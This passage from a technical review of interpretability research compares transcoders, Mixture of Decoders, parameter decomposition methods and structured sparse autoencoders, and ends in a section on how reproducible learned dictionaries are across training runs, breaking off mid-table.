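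The evidence from real language models is indirect because Lange and colleagues did not know the models' true circuits. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active atoms in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the contribution to the model's top prediction came from atoms in the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder, while with single-layer transcoders the contribution built up steadily over all layers. At least one of the two descriptions must therefore be misleading, but these results don't establish which.

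Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a cross-layer atom writes to later layers, the less it resembles a neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This would be expected if such atoms skip steps. But an atom that correctly describes a feature built up over several layers would also differ from any single neuron, so the correlations are consistent with both explanations.

### Training on the Jacobian

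Since a memorizing atom betrays itself in the Jacobian, Olah proposes adding the difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss:

‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖².

Computing the full Jacobians J_layer and J_transcoder would take a great deal of computation, but the squared Frobenius norm of their difference equals the average of ‖(J_layer − J_transcoder)v‖² over random vectors v with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1. Each sample takes little computation. In the toy model, matching the Jacobians this way removed the memorizing atom, although some of the other atoms remained slightly rotated away from the true neurons.

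A transcoder can partly get around the sparsity penalty by learning atoms with large weights and very negative offsets, which change the Jacobian but add little to the penalty. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable either. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, activating it should produce one large component in the Jacobian and about nine small ones. The small ones are side effects of superposition, and a transcoder that copied them would be harder to interpret.

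*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the Jacobian differently. It trains two TopK SAEs together, one on an MLP's input and one on its output. The input SAE's reconstruction passes through the original MLP, and the output SAE encodes the result, which gives a map from one sparse code to the other. Training penalizes both reconstruction error and the entries of this map's Jacobian, so that each input atom affects few output atoms and each output atom depends on few input atoms. With k atoms active on each side, at most k² entries are nonzero, or 1,024 for k = 32, which makes the penalty practical to compute.

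These dictionaries keep the original MLP as part of the map, so they cannot replace its mechanism with a lookup table as a transcoder can. But the connections between atoms again depend on the input, which was the problem transcoders were meant to solve. The penalty also favours atoms with few connections whether or not the layer's real units have few, so a sparse Jacobian alone is not evidence that the atoms are those units.

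## Do atoms that are whole linear maps do better than single directions?

Each transcoder atom writes one fixed vector, scaled by its coefficient, whereas an MLP layer multiplies its hidden activations by a whole matrix. Atoms that are linear maps reconstruct the layer better, but they are harder to explain and may not correspond to anything in the layer. Another approach splits the network's own weight matrices into simple parts. Using the network's own weights rules out some unfaithful descriptions, but fewer than one might expect.

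### Why single directions may be too few

A transcoder's Jacobian has low rank, so its output can vary in only as many dimensions as it has active atoms, while the output of a layer in GPT-2 small can vary in up to 768. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* that this limits how well sparse transcoders can reconstruct a layer. The argument is not conclusive, because different tokens activate different atoms, and the outputs for similar tokens may vary along only a few dimensions.

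There is independent evidence that larger units suit trained MLPs. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) approximates MLP layers with mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their many sublayers (experts) for each token. The approximation worked with far fewer active parameters than the original layer. It did not work on random Gaussian inputs with the same covariance as the real inputs, so the layer's weights alone do not explain its success.

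### How Mixture of Decoders works

Oldfield and colleagues call their replacement layer Mixture of Decoders (MxD). For an input x, it works as follows.

1. It computes hidden activations z = φ(Eᵀx), with the same width and the same kind of nonlinearity φ as the original layer. These are dense, meaning that most of them are nonzero.
2. A gate computes one number per expert, Gᵀx, and keeps the K largest as coefficients aₙ.
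3. Each active expert applies its own matrix Wₙ to z, and the output is Σₙ aₙWₙᵀz.

With separate matrices, the 21,490 experts for one layer of GPT-2 small would need about 51 billion parameters, some 400 times as many as the whole model. MxD avoids this by giving all experts a common matrix D:

Wₙ = D diag(cₙ).

Expert n has only the vector cₙ to itself, with 768 numbers. Stacked together, the matrices Wₙ form a three-way array in which every row is the Hadamard (entry-by-entry) product of a row of D and a vector cₙ. The layer now needs 37.7 million parameters in total, the same as a transcoder with 24,576 atoms. The sum over experts also simplifies to

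Σₙ aₙWₙᵀz = (Σₙ aₙcₙ) ⊙ (Dᵀz).

MxD therefore computes one dense output, Dᵀz, and rescales each of its entries. An expert with c = (1, 0.5) and coefficient 1 turns a dense output of (3, 4) into (3, 2), and one of (1, 4) into (1, 2). A flat atom would write in the same direction both times.

Oldfield and colleagues prove that every expert has the same rank as D, provided that cₙ contains no zeros, because diag(cₙ) is then invertible and multiplying by an invertible matrix does not change rank. A single active expert can therefore use as many output dimensions as the original layer, unlike the low-rank experts in some earlier designs. The experts can still be similar to one another, since each has only as many decoder parameters of its own as a transcoder atom and gets its high rank from D, which they all share.

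### Comparison with transcoders

Oldfield and colleagues trained MxDs and transcoders with equal numbers of parameters on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.2-3B. At every K they tested, inserting the MxD raised the model's loss less than inserting the transcoder. MxDs also did better than transcoders with a skip connection, although these had more parameters. The MxDs' reconstruction error was up to ten times lower, and the model's loss with an MxD inserted hardly depended on K. MxDs that copied the original layer's nonlinearity were much more accurate than versions with ReLU.

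However, K measures different things in the two methods. With K = 32, the outputs of a transcoder and an MxD both depend on 32 coefficients, but the MxD's output also depends on 3,072 dense hidden activations. An MxD could even copy the original layer exactly with one expert, without decomposing anything. E and D would only need to contain the original weights, and the expert would need c = (1, …, 1) and a constant coefficient of 1.

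Trained MxDs do this to some extent. Oldfield and colleagues found that one shared expert learns a common transformation, so the other K − 1 can specialize. This may be why the loss barely depends on K. They also trained MxDs without a shared expert, which performed slightly worse, but the experts in those models still share the dense map D. A more informative test would be to keep only the shared expert and measure how much performance remains.

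The experts were about as interpretable as transcoder atoms. Across 34 classification tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news article, the best single experts were competitive with the best single atoms. But the classifiers used only the gate's value, which is the projection of the input onto one direction, so the results would be the same whatever the expert's matrix did.

Steering does use the expert's matrix. Oldfield and colleagues added 100·Wₙᵀz to the layer's output for each of 100 experts and let the model continue the prompt "Let's talk about". Two language models rated the continuations for a shared theme and for fluency. MxDs and transcoders showed a similar trade-off between these ratings, so whole maps had no clear advantage over fixed directions in this test.

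### Is a full-rank map still an explanation?

To explain a transcoder atom, we have to say when it is active and what it writes. We can tell when an MxD expert is active equally well from its gate, but what the expert writes depends on thousands of dense hidden activations, and explaining Dᵀz is about as hard as explaining the original layer. The vector cₙ is simple, but it rescales individual entries of the model's activation, which may not mean anything on their own. At best, an MxD shows which tokens need similar processing, without making that processing much easier to understand.

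Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the parts of any decomposition must be simple. Otherwise, the whole network could count as a complete decomposition with only one part.

### Splitting the weights into components

Goodfire, the company where several of these researchers work, objects that activation dictionaries treat a layer's weights as a black box. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights into parts that must add up to the original weights, and only a few of these parts should be necessary for any one input.

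Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each component P_c is a full set of weights, as large as the network's own weights θ. Training minimizes three losses:

- **Faithfulness:** the mean squared difference between θ and Σ P_c.
- **Minimality:** the difference between the network's output and the output with only k components. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate which k components matter most.
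- **Simplicity:** the sum of the singular values of the active components' matrices, each raised to a power below one. This pushes small singular values towards zero and so lowers the rank.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks with known parts. One network compresses five features into two dimensions and reconstructs them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). If only feature j is active, only column j of W matters, so the natural parts are five rank-one matrices, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere. A singular value decomposition cannot find all five, because a 2×5 matrix has at most two singular components. APD did find all five. The columns it learned had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with the true columns but were 11% too short. With 40 features in ten dimensions, the average similarity was 0.996 and the learned columns were 6.5% too short.

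In a harder test, a network used 50 neurons to approximate 100 functions of the form xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). APD found a component for each function even though the functions shared neurons, and it did so again when the neurons were spread over two layers. But some components also computed part of a second function.

### Testing parts by random ablation

APD has to store many copies of the network's weights and works only with a well-chosen k. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces u_cv_cᵀ, and there can be more pieces than the rank of the matrix. A small learned function estimates each piece's causal importance g_c for the current input, between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the piece by

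m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)r_c,

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays fully on, and a piece with importance 0 gets a random strength. The network must still produce its original output, while a penalty keeps the importances low. A piece therefore counts as unnecessary only if the network works with any amount of it.

In the two compression networks, the columns SPD recovered had a cosine of 1.000 with the true columns and lengths within about 1% of theirs. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey then inserted a 2×2 identity matrix into the smaller network. SPD used two pieces for it, the minimum for a rank-two matrix, and left the others near zero. A transcoder for the same linear map could keep splitting it into narrower atoms as its dictionary grew.

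The two methods disagreed about the output matrix of the network with 100 functions. APD split it into about 100 components, one per function. SPD found 50 pieces that were active together, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey interpret as a single unit of rank 50. They attribute APD's answer to a poor choice of k, but they were unsure beforehand which answer was correct. With a stronger penalty on importance, SPD also produced roughly one piece per function, but its output was then less accurate, which favours the rank-50 answer. Both methods train their parts to add up to the same weights, so this requirement did not settle the question.

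### Decomposing a language model

VPD, the version that Bushnaq and colleagues applied to a language model, also searches for the most damaging combination of ablations. It adds a penalty on pieces that are necessary for many tokens, because a rank-one piece can still combine unrelated mechanisms, for example if they write in the same direction.

The four-layer model has 67 million parameters. VPD had 38,912 pieces available for the model's 24 weight matrices and used about 10,000 of them. On average, 205 were necessary per token.

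| Pieces switched on | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All pieces | 2.72 |
| Necessary pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after 12% of its training compute, so the necessary pieces alone leave out much of what it learned.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. VPD did better at equal sparsity than transcoders trained in the usual way, layer by layer. But VPD trains on the model's final output, and some transcoders that were also trained on that output beat it. The best of them raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32–0.42 for VPD.

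Those transcoders were trained with the original model's activations as inputs. When their inputs instead contained the errors of earlier replacements, they raised the loss by about 2.9–3.5, while VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42. The transcoders had evidently adapted to their training conditions instead of learning what each MLP computes. This is good evidence that VPD is more faithful, though its advantage may come more from the random ablations than from the requirement that its pieces add up to the weights.

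Removing individual pieces gives more direct evidence. After the text "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing one important MLP piece lowered this to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The model then favoured other closing symbols, such as ")". However, although a circuit of 14 pieces made the correct prediction with everything else switched off, it failed completely when the experimenters set the other pieces to the most damaging strengths.

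Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a piece that was active at the start of emoticons, an example they describe as cherry-picked. They changed its write direction so that the model would predict "o", as in the surprised face ":o". The edit worked, but a small weight update trained on 947 examples gave a better trade-off between the intended change and side effects.

### Results on larger models

Bushnaq and colleagues consider the approach "more-or-less ready" for larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, found otherwise when they decomposed one weight matrix in each of three models. In their test, a language model was given four texts on which one piece was active and one text from a different piece, and had to pick the odd one out, which guessing would get right 20% of the time.

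| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |

In ASPD, their own method, each active piece contributes (v_c·x)u_c to the matrix's output. A sparse dictionary is trained at the same time, and its features determine which pieces are active. If a piece were active exactly when v_c·x is positive, it would contribute ReLU(v_c·x)u_c, as a transcoder atom does.

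Cao and colleagues train the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output, without requiring them to add up to the matrix. When they also trained the transcoder with VPD's losses for summing to the matrix and for ablations, most results got worse. They also removed selected pieces from the weights of Qwen-3-8B to change one target feature. Compared with removing random pieces, this made the effect 6.7 times as concentrated on the target with ASPD, 2.5 times with the transcoder and 0.9 times with VPD.

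The comparison may disadvantage VPD, because Bushnaq and colleagues designed it for whole networks and tuned it on a much shallower one. On their own model, VPD's pieces were about as interpretable as atoms from ordinary transcoders. ASPD's higher scores also don't mean that it is more faithful to the weights, since its pieces could be easier to interpret because they follow patterns in the activations. But VPD's near-chance scores give little reason to think it already works on larger models.

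### What adding up to the weights guarantees

An MxD or a transcoder replaces the layer, and nothing ensures that it behaves like the layer on inputs unlike its training data. Parts that add up exactly to the weights reproduce the network on every input when all of them are on. VPD makes the sum exact by adding a remainder, the difference between each matrix and the sum of its pieces, and always counts this remainder as unnecessary. Braun and colleagues point out that parts can reproduce the network's behaviour without adding up to its weights, since different weights can produce the same behaviour.

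The guarantee covers only the sum of the parts. Suppose a network has a single weight, 2, and someone splits it into 2, 2 and −2, claiming that one input uses only the first part and another uses only the second. The parts add up to the weight and both outputs are correct, but the two separate mechanisms are invented. Bushnaq and colleagues describe doing the same for a whole training set, by inventing a component for every example and adding one more that corrects the sum. The result is a lookup table that contains no information about how the network works.

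Random ablations reveal this trick. For the first input, the other two parts are supposedly unnecessary, so changing their strengths should not affect the output. But with half of the second part and none of the third, the weight is 2 + 1 = 3. The evidence for faithfulness therefore comes mainly from the ablations, and VPD passes the adversarial ones only when the search for damaging strengths is short. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160.

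Complete robustness may be the wrong goal, because a search can combine many tiny effects from parts that hardly matter in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much robustness is enough. The sum also does not show whether VPD selects the right pieces for an input. A separate transformer makes that selection using activations from all layers, so part of the explanation depends on a network that nobody has explained.

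*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) warns that parameter decomposition may produce parts that give the right output by a different mechanism than the network's. It also shows how much the parts depend on the text used to find them. When the researchers decomposed a four-layer transformer using only a narrow set of texts, 77 parts remained in use. The same texts activated at least 1,708 parts in a decomposition of that model based on its full data.

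## Is it the layer's form that matters, or the form of the data?

A competing explanation is that some dictionaries work better than others because their assumptions fit how concepts are arranged in the activations, whatever operation the layer performs. For SAEs this is partly true by construction, because they train on activations alone. If two layers produced identical activations by different operations, the same training run would return the same dictionary for both. The layer's form can therefore help an SAE only if it leaves a recognizable shape in the activations. Transcoders and weight decompositions have more information about the layer, because they also use its input or its weights.

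### What an encoder can detect

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) use the form of an SAE's encoder to work out which concepts the SAE can detect. An atom can represent a single concept only if its receptive field contains that concept's activations and no others.

| Encoder | Atom i is active when | Receptive field | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | wᵢ·x exceeds a threshold | everything on one side of a plane | those that a plane separates from the rest |
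| TopK | wᵢ·x is among the k largest projections | cones from the origin | those that differ in direction and have equal dimension |

The cones arise because doubling x doubles every projection without changing their order (ignoring offsets). Equal dimension is required because TopK gives every activation the same number of atoms.

To test these limits, Hindupur and colleagues generated clusters of points in a plane, one for each concept. No straight line could separate the clusters near the origin from the others. They scored atoms by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. ReLU and JumpReLU atoms reached 1 on a separable cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inseparable one. In another experiment, they used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with dimensions ranging from 6 to 126. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's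 dimension.

They also designed SpaDE, an encoder without these limits. It uses the distances between an activation and a set of prototypes, and its coefficients are non-negative and sum to one. Its atoms can therefore be active in small enclosed regions, and they reached an F1 of 1 on both kinds of cluster. SpaDE also had the best single-concept atoms on the vision model DINOv2 and on a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar.

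The limits on ReLU and TopK follow from geometry. SpaDE's success is weaker evidence because every point in the synthetic data belongs to exactly one cluster. Such data suits an encoder that represents each point as a weighted average of prototypes, but under superposition an activation is a sum of several features. None of these experiments involves intervening on a network.

### Concepts that form curves

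Some concepts vary continuously, such as temperature, or repeat in a cycle, such as the days of the week. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B's activations for such concepts lie on smooth curves and surfaces, called manifolds. When they gradually moved an activation from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly. The arrangement of the activations therefore affects what the model does.

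Suppose that a concept forms a ring in a plane. A flat dictionary can represent it in several ways:

- **Compact capture:** a small fixed group of atoms spans the plane, and their coefficients serve as coordinates for every point on the ring.
- **Shattering:** each atom covers its own stretch of the ring, and atoms for different stretches are rarely active together.
- **Dilution:** the stretches overlap, so many partly redundant atoms are active, but no small group can reconstruct the whole ring.

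Bhalla and colleagues call the last two tiling. They prove that compact capture follows if k atoms span the concept's k-dimensional subspace, the reconstruction error is small, and every two atoms in the dictionary have a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). This limit is 1/3 for a ring in a plane and 1/9 for a five-dimensional concept. The theorem assumes an idealized method of choosing coefficients. SAE coefficients are usually non-negative, so two atoms can only represent points in the wedge between them, and a ring around the origin needs at least three atoms.

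In synthetic data with 48 known manifolds, very few active atoms in a TopK SAE led to shattering, about four gave the most compact capture, and more led to dilution. Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of flat SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. For each manifold, they added atoms in order of variance explained. The total variance explained kept rising well after the number of atoms passed the manifold's number of dimensions, which indicates dilution.

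The individual atoms were often easy to label. On the manifold for years, some were active on every tenth year and so tracked the last digit, while others tracked the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes one atom for cold weather and another for extreme heat at opposite ends of the temperature manifold. These labels are accurate locally, but they don't show that the atoms belong to one continuous variable.

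To find atoms that belong together, Bhalla and colleagues recorded each atom as on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = −1) and fitted an Ising model, a model from physics for interacting units:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ).

The number hᵢ accounts for how often atom i is active. Jᵢⱼ is positive if two atoms tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for all other atoms. Groups with strong couplings of either sign matched the known manifolds for colours, temperature and political bias. One group revealed a manifold the researchers had not known about, for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Cosine similarity between atoms did not recover the groups, because atoms that cover distant parts of a curve can point in different directions.

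Bhalla and colleagues fitted these SAEs to the residual stream, the running sum of the layers' outputs. No single operation produced that sum, so the fragmentation is easier to explain by a mismatch between straight atoms and curved concepts than by a mismatch with a layer's form.

### Groups of atoms that share a subspace

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, give two mathematical reasons for fragmentation. One is geometric. If a concept fills part of a d-dimensional subspace and only k < d atoms may represent it at a time, the number of atoms needed for a maximum error ε grows at least in proportion to

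(t/ε)^((d−k)/k),

where t is the length of the activation. For d = 3 and k = 1, halving the error requires about four times as many atoms.

The other reason is the penalty on the sum of the coefficients. Reconstructing the activation (1, 1) from the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives a penalty of 2, while using a third atom along (0.71, 0.71) gives a penalty of 1.41. Training therefore favours the third atom even though the first two already span the plane. This argument does not apply to TopK, which has no such penalty.

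Their alternative, SASA, makes a subspace the unit of the dictionary:

1. Divide the atoms into groups of r, and compute r coefficients pₖ = Eₖh for each group from the activation h.
2. Keep the s groups whose coefficient vectors are longest, and set the others to zero.
3. Add up Dₖpₖ over the remaining groups, where the columns of Dₖ are the group's atoms.

Training also penalizes the sum of the singular values of each product DₖEₖ, which lowers the rank of groups that are larger than necessary. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for a single concept spread evenly over a sphere in its subspace, the best solution uses one group that spans exactly this subspace. They have not extended the proof to several concepts. Even for a single concept, the data determine the subspace but not the directions inside it, as with block-term decompositions.

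They compared SASA with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. All dictionaries had 24,576 atoms and 120 active coefficients, which SASA arranged in 20 active groups of six. Absorption occurs when an atom for a general property stays inactive because a more specific atom already represents the input. For example, an atom for words starting with S might stay inactive on "snake" if that word has its own atom.

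| Measure | SASA | Best flat SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the model's loss recovered | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Absorption, first letters | 11.3% | 21.7% |
| Absorption, ten concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Predicting the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Automated interpretability score | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The advantage on first letters depends on the settings. With twice as many atoms, absorption was 13.2% for TopK and 16.6% for SASA. The advantage on concept families, such as weekdays and countries, was more consistent.

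The member test measures how well the coefficients of one SASA group, or of up to six flat atoms, identify a member of a family, such as the weekday a text mentions. But Dalili and Mahdavi considered only atoms that were active on at least half of a family's examples. A flat dictionary with a separate atom for each weekday would identify the day perfectly, but none of those atoms would qualify. In a smaller dictionary with 30 active coefficients, raising the limit from six flat atoms to 24 changed none of the three baselines' scores, probably because too few atoms qualified. SASA's coefficients can also be negative, so six of them can carry more information than six non-negative ones.

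SASA was tested causally on Mistral-7B. Each prompt contained a sentence naming a month or weekday, then repeated that sentence up to the name. Removing the activation's component in the month group's subspace lowered the total probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%. Doing the same with the weekday group lowered the probability of weekday names from 90.0% to 45.2%. Removing other groups' subspaces, random subspaces or random vectors of equal length had little effect. In prompts without a month, adding the month group's average contribution at double strength raised the probability of month names from 5.6% to 78.7%.

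These are good controls for whether the subspace matters, but the test had no flat SAE for comparison. It also measured the probability of any month rather than the correct month. The addition used a single average direction, so it would have worked just as well even if the group's other dimensions carried no information.

Grouped atoms also suit vision models. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) reports that grouped atoms describe activations more compactly than single directions, and that the concepts they capture typically have two to four dimensions. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) adds object labels to training to help each group represent a single concept.

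### Products of features

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, question a different assumption, that features only add up. Their example is "Starbucks", whose meaning is more than "star" plus "coffee". PolySAE keeps the ordinary encoder, which gives a sparse code z, and changes the decoder. It compresses the code to a shorter list u = Uᵀz and computes

x̂ = b + C₁u + λ₂C₂(u ⊙ u) + λ₃C₃(u ⊙ u ⊙ u).

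The products use only the first few entries of u, such as 64 of 768 in GPT-2 small. Multiplying out u ⊙ u gives a term for every pair of active features, with strength zᵢzⱼ and a direction that depends on both. The weights of all these pairs form a three-way array, which the formula represents as a CP decomposition with 64 terms. This adds only about 3% more parameters.

The entry-by-entry products can remove the rotation ambiguity, because C₂ generally cannot undo a rotation's effect on them. Koromilas and colleagues require the columns of U to be perpendicular and say that this removes the ambiguity, but that requirement alone cannot do so, just as it cannot in the Tucker decomposition.

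PolySAEs were trained on the residual streams of four models, using three sparsity rules. When a single atom was used to classify texts by topic, language or sentiment, the average F1 was about 8 percentage points higher than with ordinary SAEs. The gain averaged 12 points on GPT-2 small but only 3 on Gemma-2-2B, the largest model.

The reconstruction error casts doubt on the explanation. An ordinary SAE is a PolySAE with λ₂ = λ₃ = 0, so if activations contained important products, the richer decoder should have reduced the error. But the error was higher in seven of the twelve comparisons, lower in three and equal in two. The higher F1 may come from the constraints on U. In an ablation on GPT-2 small, making the columns perpendicular raised F1 from 75.0 to 77.9, but all versions included the products, so the ablation does not show what they contribute.

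The strength of a learned pair was almost unrelated to how often its two features occurred together (r = 0.06). Koromilas and colleagues take this as a sign of real composition, but random weights would also show no correlation. More informatively, a language model rated 8,550 of 70,000 strongly interacting pairs as clear combinations of their two features.

To test for causal effects, the researchers steered GPT-2 small towards 27 combined concepts by adding two features' linear atoms, dᵢ + dⱼ, to its activations. For 21 of the concepts, the target word's average rank improved more with PolySAE's atoms than with an ordinary SAE's. With the atoms for "Canada" and "oil", for example, the model completed a prompt about a pipeline with "Keystone XL". But the steering left out the product terms, so it tests only whether PolySAE learns better linear atoms. The researchers also drew the 27 concepts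 from pairs that PolySAE had learned, which favours PolySAE.

### Selecting atoms one at a time

Concepts can also form hierarchies, such as animal, dog and poodle. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that ordinary encoders handle these badly because they select all atoms at once, which works reliably only if the atoms are nearly perpendicular. Their Matching Pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) picks the atom with the largest projection, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains.

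With the atoms (1, 0), (0.9, 0.44) and (0, 1), the activation (3, 0.5) has projections 3, 2.92 and 0.5. An encoder that selects two atoms at once by projection keeps the first two, which are nearly redundant. Matching Pursuit takes the first atom, which leaves a residual of (0, 0.5), and then the third, which completes the reconstruction.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), a companion paper by the same group, tests MP-SAE on 20 artificial concepts in a two-level tree, where directions on different levels are perpendicular. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs merged child concepts with their parents. Matryoshka SAEs kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between siblings. MP-SAE recovered both kinds of structure unless siblings overlapped strongly. The test fairly demonstrates what the method can do, but perpendicular levels are the arrangement that suits it best.

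On four vision models, MP-SAE explained more variance than the other SAEs at equal sparsity. On CLIP, which represents images and captions in one space, it learned many atoms that respond to both, while ordinary SAEs mostly learned separate atoms for each. None of these comparisons involved intervening on the model.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) gives a reason to distrust the gain in variance explained. On synthetic data with known features, MP-SAEs explained more variance as the features overlapped more, yet recovered the true features less well. The atoms above show how this can happen. The activation (2, 1) is twice the first atom plus the third, but its largest projection, 2.24, is onto the second, so matching pursuit picks the second atom first. Subtracting that atom's contribution leaves almost nothing, so one wrong atom reconstructs the activation almost perfectly.

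### Observations that would separate the two accounts

SASA and PolySAE improve some measures on the residual stream, where there is no single operation for a dictionary to match. This supports the view that the form of the data matters, although several of the measures favour the new dictionaries by design. The results don't rule out that the layer's form matters, because nobody has compared these dictionaries with one matched to a layer.

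A direct test would be to train models with bilinear, gated and ungated MLPs on the same text, check that concepts such as weekdays form similar curves in all of them, and fit flat, grouped and quadratic dictionaries to each. The quadratic atoms should do best in the bilinear model if the layer's form is decisive, and should have about the same advantage or disadvantage in all three if the data's form is decisive. Existing comparisons come close to this test but leave too many other differences uncontrolled. Dooms and Gauderis's gated and ungated models also differed in age and ability, and all three recurrent layers in Young's comparison add outer products.

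The reverse experiment keeps the layer and changes its inputs. Shuffling the text would remove much of the structure in the data but leave the layer's weights and arithmetic unchanged. If an advantage disappeared under shuffling, it would have depended on the data. The mixtures of experts showed this pattern when they approximated MLP layers on real inputs but failed on random ones, though they were not sparse dictionaries.

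Neither experiment would settle which dictionary is more faithful, since good reconstruction does not guarantee the right response to an intervention. To test faithfulness, one could build two small layers that give the same outputs on all training inputs, one by multiplying two projections and the other by using a lookup table. SAEs trained on these outputs would be equally good for both layers. Changing the inputs to combinations absent from training would then make the layers respond differently, and a transcoder with quadratic atoms should predict the multiplying layer's response better than the lookup table's.

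## Why do matched dictionaries still differ between training runs?

Giving atoms the same form as a layer's operation has not made them reproducible so far. The rank-one atoms of WriteSAE and the quadratic atoms of bilinear autoencoders both change considerably between runs, although the theorems on outer products show that much larger dictionaries can be unique. Those theorems assume that the atoms reconstruct the data exactly, but the trained dictionaries only approximate it.

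### How much flat dictionaries differ

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same text in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. They counted an atom as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same atom in the other run, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 atoms for an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42% of their atoms, and two with 131,072 atoms for an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When they trained nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the atoms in one run still had no match in any of the other eight.

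Some of the unmatched atoms were easy to explain. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting which texts would activate it. An accurate explanation therefore doesn't indicate that another run would find the same atom.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 atoms each on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each atom reappeared. They compared only decoder vectors, again with a threshold of 0.7. On average, an atom reappeared in 75% of the other runs. About 52% of atoms reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% in at most 5%.

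The atoms that rarely reappeared also mattered less to the model. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to compensate. Removing the stable atoms still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more. In a control with a randomly initialized GPT-2, the share of stable atoms fell sharply, but automated explanations could still score well.

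### Atoms change with dictionary size

A canonical set of features would be unique, complete and indivisible. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested completeness and indivisibility on SAEs of different sizes. They inserted single atoms from a larger GPT-2 SAE into a smaller one. If an atom had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every atom in the smaller dictionary, adding it usually lowered the reconstruction error, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. Adding a more similar atom usually raised the error because it duplicated existing atoms, but it could be swapped in for them.

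To test whether atoms can be divided, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the atoms of the first. It split an atom for "Einstein" into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Training for sparsity encourages atoms that combine concepts in this way. Suppose each input shows one of three shapes in one of three colours. A dictionary with six atoms, one for each shape and colour, needs two active atoms to describe an input, while a dictionary with nine atoms, one for each combination, needs only one. The dictionary that sparsity favours therefore depends on how many atoms the researcher allows.

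Rank-one atoms offer some protection here. If "blue" and "square" correspond to two outer products with different keys and different values, their sum has rank two, so no rank-one atom can represent the combination. But if the two share a key or a value, their sum has rank one, and a single atom can represent it.

### Agreement between matched dictionaries

Young trained WriteSAE with three random seeds. The number of atoms in each of Young's two groups, registers and bundles, varied by only 4–12%, but fewer than 1% of individual atoms recurred with a cosine similarity above 0.9. This comparison is stricter than those for flat SAEs because the seed also changed which data was used for training, and because a rank-one atom has to match in both vectors, which makes 0.9 harder to reach. Inactive atoms may lower the figure further. If the percentage is of all 2,048 atoms, 1% would be about 20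 atoms, or 6% of the 316 active ones.

Dooms and colleagues compared bilinear autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties. When they matched the atoms one to one, they found similarity scores of only 15–50%. A separate measure, which compares the spaces the dictionaries capture regardless of how the atoms divide them up, exceeded 90% for runs with similar penalties.

| Dictionary | What differed between runs | Measure | Result |
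|---|---|---|---|
| Flat SAE, Pythia-160M (Paulo and Belrose) | starting weights | encoder and decoder cosines of at least 0.7 | 42% of atoms |
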